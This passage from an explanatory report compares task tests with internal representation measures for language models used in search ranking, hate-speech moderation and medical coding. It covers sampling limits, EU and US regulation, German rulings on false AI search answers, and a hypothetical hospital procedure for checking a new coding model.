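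One reply is that task tests miss rare inputs. If a fault affects one post in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 posts has a 74% chance of containing no affected post, and it would take about 30,000 posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Similarly, a test would have missed the fault in the classifier that labelled "gay" as toxic if none of the test comments had contained the word. An internal test could have given a warning, because the original RoBERTa model had an especially strong negative association with the word.

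But Steed and colleagues also used a task test: they found the fault by giving the finished classifier a single word. HateCheck similarly uses texts that people wrote to cover cases a random sample might miss. An internal test has no special advantage here, because someone still has to think of the word. A program could compute valence scores for thousands of words without labelled posts and flag the odd ones for a reviewer, but it could just as easily run those words through the classifier.

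A model's output can hide its associations. Hodel and colleagues found that the Mistral chatbot appeared free of gender bias with one prompt but not with another, while the other Mistral model showed the opposite pattern. Four of the eight models Abdullah X tested always declined to guess someone's status from a surname when allowed to, but three of those four showed a clear association when they had to answer. A company that tried only one prompt could wrongly conclude that its model had no bias.

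This is a good argument for using several prompts but a weaker one for looking inside the model, because internal scores can also fail to show associations, as GPT-2's did before Wolfe and Caliskan removed its dominant directions. The hidden association with surnames had little effect on the decisions that Abdullah X tested, though it could still matter in a task where the model has less evidence about the person.

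The case for internal measures may be stronger in search. The bias studies mostly tested systems in which a trained model turns the vectors into a decision, as in moderation and medical coding. Dense search ranks pages directly from their vectors, so the studies' negative results may not apply to it.

Supporters of internal measures would need to show that a measure improves on the forecasts people can already make. A company could test this by fine-tuning many versions of a medical-coding model, recording an internal score and an F1 score for each, and then counting their errors on charts from a different hospital. It would have to choose the layer, words and formula for the internal score before seeing the errors. The internal score would be useful if it helped predict errors among versions with the same F1. If the true partial correlation were 0.3, about as large as RPAM's, the company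 would need around 85 versions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

People who think task tests are enough also need to support their claim, by collecting faults that appeared only after a system went into use and checking whether a test of practical size would have caught them. If targeted task tests would have caught nearly all of these faults, internal measures could add little. The companies that run these systems have the records needed for such a study, and outsiders mostly don't.

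## What is checked before and during use, and who requires it

Most of the records these companies keep come from checks on results. Search companies compare result pages, social media platforms relabel samples of posts, and hospitals recode samples of charts. Engineers may also inspect their models' vectors privately, but none of the main EU and US rules relevant to these three uses requires measuring the models' internal representations.

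### What operators check now

Google pays outside raters to score search results against published guidelines, which cover how well a result meets the searcher's need and how trustworthy the page is. Raters can also compare the old and new versions of a result page side by side. In a live experiment, engineers show the new version to a small share of users and compare their behavior with that of users who see the old one.

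These methods should catch a fault that affects many queries, but they are weaker on rare queries and on mistakes that users don't notice. Someone who read the dangerous seizure advice described earlier might have closed the page satisfied, which would look like a success in the data. Google also trains RankEmbed partly on raters' scores, so a mistake that raters share could enter the model and then pass their review.

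Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of content views that break a rule, by having people label a random sample of views. This catches hateful posts that every automated system missed, but not harmless posts that the platform removed, because nobody views those any more. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If 1 view in 1,000 contains hate speech, a sample of 10,000 views should contain about 10 cases, but could easily contain from 4 to 16.

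Appeals reveal only the wrongful removals that users contest. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 5% of the others do, there are 750 appeals, of which 300 should succeed. The success rate would then be 40%, four times the actual error rate of 10%.

Hospitals audit coding by having an experienced coder review a sample of charts. This can catch both false and missing codes, although an auditor who sees the software's answer first may accept it too readily. Insurers also review bills. They have good reason to look for unsupported diagnoses that raise the payment, but little reason to look for missing ones. Both may overlook a missing code that doesn't affect payment, such as the family history of breast cancer in the invented note.

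None of these checks involves looking inside the model.

### Accuracy reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish reports on their content moderation, but exempts most small companies. For automated systems, the reports must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language. Meta's recent public claims about its new systems don't include this breakdown.

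The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that its literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't suit a task where one answer is rare. In the earlier example of a million posts with 1,000 hateful ones, the classifier that caught 90% of the hate speech was right on 99.0% of posts, but a system that flagged nothing would be right on 99.9%. Wei and colleagues instead interpret the law as requiring companies to report precision and recall. The law also doesn't specify which posts a company should measure accuracy on or who decides the right answers.

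Reviewers can estimate precision with fairly little work by checking a sample of flagged posts. Recall also depends on the hateful posts that the system missed. In the same example, there are 100 of these among 989,110 unflagged posts, so reviewers would have to read almost half a million randomly chosen unflagged posts to find 50. A platform can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the cut-off and adjusting for this in the calculation, but it would then learn little about hate speech that the model scored near zero.

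The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common reporting templates, which companies have had to use since July 2025. The largest platforms and search engines report every six months, within two months of the end of each period, and must keep the reports public for at least five years. The Commission says the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

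The number of moderation decisions a company reports doesn't show how many were wrong. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* makes this point about Meta's disclosures and argues that any measure of a system's mistakes needs human judgement. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in Instagram's compliance data as possible signs of misreporting. This is a useful test of honesty and record-keeping, but it can't detect an error that the company repeats in every document.

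### Audits that could look inside a model

Zornetta (2026) describes independent audits as one of the DSA's most significant answers to platform disclosures that nobody could verify. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give auditors access to the data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises they need, and to explain its relevant algorithms. Auditors choose their own samples, with attention to minorities and vulnerable groups where appropriate. They also check the company's mandatory disclosures for material errors.

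An auditor could probably use these powers to run a probe on a platform's moderation model, but the regulation gives auditors little reason to. They judge whether a company has met its legal duties, using criteria based partly on controls and benchmarks the company supplies. They have to test an algorithm directly only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or decide a test is necessary. If a company measures only its system's decisions, its auditors will probably concentrate on those decisions too.

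The accuracy reports cover only moderation, so Google doesn't have to publish an error rate for its ranking. Because it operates a very large search engine, it has to assess whether its service creates serious risks, such as to public health or fundamental rights. Auditors review that assessment, but a company can describe such risks without measuring any vectors.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

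On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked for public comments on using large language models in moderation, and CyberWell responded. The Board asked how these models compare with older classifiers and human review, when a case should go to a person, how to prevent bias and invented explanations, and how well the models handle images, video and languages with little training data. It also asked how companies should explain decisions to users, and how to test and audit the systems.

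The Board has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system, so it may be able to judge the disagreement between Meta and its employees better than other outsiders can. The announcement doesn't specify whether this access extends to the model's activations or only to its decisions. The Board also plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, but the announcement proposes no particular measure. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but the guidance will not bind Meta or any other company.

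### German rulings on false AI answers

German courts have decided who is responsible for a false answer after it appears. In May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on AI Overviews that linked a publishing house to scams and subscription traps. One overview began by affirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. It cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and did not mention the publisher.

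Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links. The court rejected both arguments. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. The DSA's protection for companies that host other people's content therefore did not apply. The court banned most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

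The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with its source pages. It did not decide whether Google must do this before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained twice. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google would appeal.

In September a court in Aachen applied similar reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the system attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor told Google of the mistake the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The court concluded that Google could have discovered the error by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI.

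Google won a case in Berlin in June, but on a different legal question. A perfume company had complained that AI answers used its trademarks to direct people to cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court found that Google was not using the trademarks to sell its own products. The court also noted that the answers stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The three decisions suggest that Google faces more legal risk when an answer departs from its sources. However, all three come from regional courts, and the Munich and Aachen rulings are only interim orders.

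These rulings give Google a reason to check answers against their sources, as the audits of AI Overviews did. In the Munich case, comparing the answer with the cited warning would have caught the error, because the warning didn't mention the publisher. The Aachen mistake is harder to catch automatically, because if the checking software also confuses the two professors, it can treat a page about one as support for a claim about the other.

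One correct answer doesn't prove that Google has fixed a fault. LG Berlin II (2026) notes that the software writes a new answer for every query and that the answers are not reliably repeatable. If a false claim appears in 5% of answers, 20 queries have only a 64% chance of producing it at least once, and a tester would need 59 for a 95% chance. The Munich court likewise decided that removing one answer did not rule out a repetition.

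### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are intended for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Others are regulated products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test them against metrics chosen in advance and state their accuracy. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

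The delay makes little difference to the three uses because, on a plain reading of the Act, none of them is normally high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes neither web search nor hate-speech moderation. It does include systems intended to influence elections, but ordinary ranking and moderation don't have that purpose.

Medical coding comes closer to being on the high-risk list, which covers systems that assess people's eligibility for public healthcare or set the price of their health insurance. Software that assigns billing codes to a completed hospital stay does neither. An insurer's pricing model could be high-risk if it used those codes, and a coding product that also suggested diagnoses to doctors could count as a medical device. Courts may have to decide how to classify products that combine these functions.

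Even a high-risk system would not need a test of its representations. The Act requires metrics that suit the system's purpose, so a developer could choose an intrinsic measure or rely entirely on task tests. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as Gemini. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks. The European Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to measure the model's vectors.

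### American rules on clinical software and billing

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device. Federal law exempts software that supports hospital administration, including claims and billing, so a tool that only assigns billing codes doesn't need the agency's approval. The law also exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. That condition doesn't cover how well the model's vectors represent medical terms.

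Billing rules apply to a claim whether a person or software chose the codes. Hospitals must use the official code sets and follow the coding guidelines. Under the False Claims Act, an organisation that knowingly bills the government for something false can owe three times the loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a hospital that ignored clear signs that its software was adding false diagnoses could still be liable even if no employee had typed them.

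The government also has reviewers compare a sample of Medicare claims with the medical records to estimate how much it pays improperly. This can uncover faulty coding, but only after the hospital has sent the bill. Federal law sets no minimum F1 score or other pass mark that coding software must meet before a hospital uses it. The threat of triple damages gives hospitals a much stronger reason to look for codes that raise bills improperly than to look for conditions the software missed.

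### Who can measure a model's representations

If a rule did require intrinsic measures, testers would have trouble getting the necessary access. The table shows what they need for each type of check.

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Task test | The system's output |
| RPAM, the measure based on token probabilities | Probabilities for particular words chosen by the tester |
| VAST, effective rank or a probe | Vectors from a chosen layer |
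| Erasing or swapping a property | The ability to change vectors while the model runs |

Google and Meta can do all of this with their own models, but a hospital usually can't, especially if it buys coding software from a vendor that rents a closed model from another company. In that case, the vendor doesn't have the weights either.

Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text. Some also return probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens. That is not enough for calculating RPAM, which requires the probability of "filth" after "joy" even if it is tiny. Services that sell embeddings return a vector, so customers can apply cosines, geometric measures and probes to that output, but they don't normally get the vectors from earlier layers.

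The companies have commercial reasons for these limits, because the weights are valuable and detailed probabilities can help a competitor copy a model. They could run the tests themselves and publish the scores, but outsiders would then have to trust them, as they once had to trust platforms' transparency reports. Tests run by an independent auditor inside the company would be more convincing. The DSA gives auditors of very large platforms a right of access that could allow such tests, but a hospital would have to negotiate access in its contract or use a model with downloadable weights.

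### An illustration: checking a new coding model

The following check is hypothetical, not an existing standard. A hospital is deciding whether to replace its medical coding model with a newer one, and its engineers can read the internal vectors of both models.

1. **Data.** The hospital takes 1,000 recent charts that neither model saw in training. Two coders work on each chart without seeing the models' answers, and a third settles disagreements. The coders also write 400 pairs of short notes that differ only in whether the patient has a condition or the doctor has ruled it out.
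2. **Task measures.** For each model, the engineers compute micro-F1 and recall on rare codes. They count the charts on which it adds an unsupported code that raises the payment, and the pairs in which it codes both notes correctly.
3. **Intrinsic measure.** They train a linear probe on each model to separate confirmed conditions from ruled-out ones, using the vectors for the words that name the condition. They test it on conditions that were not in the probe's training data, and train a control probe on shuffled labels.
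4. **Comparison.** Both models process the same charts and notes, so the engineers can count the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong.
5. **Decision rule.** The hospital sets the rule before seeing any results. It rejects the new model if micro-F1 or rare-code recall falls by more than 0.01, if the model fails more than 20 of the 400 pairs, or if it adds significantly more unsupported codes that raise payments. If the model passes but its probe's AUROC is more than 0.05 below the old model's, coders review another 200 charts that mention ruled-out conditions before the hospital decides.

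Suppose the new model raises micro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.63 but adds an unsupported, payment-raising code on 25 charts where the old model doesn't. The old model makes this error on 10 charts where the new one doesn't. If the two models were equally prone to this error, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time. The hospital would reject the new model despite its better F1, because the extra errors could lead to false bills.

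A probe result can lead to more work but isn't grounds for rejecting a model, because the evidence that internal scores predict behaviour is too weak. The score is still worth recording, since the hospital has already paid for the labelled notes. After several model updates, the hospital could check whether drops in the score tended to come before errors that the other tests had missed. A hospital with a closed model couldn't run the probe, but it could still run every test that can lead to a rejection.
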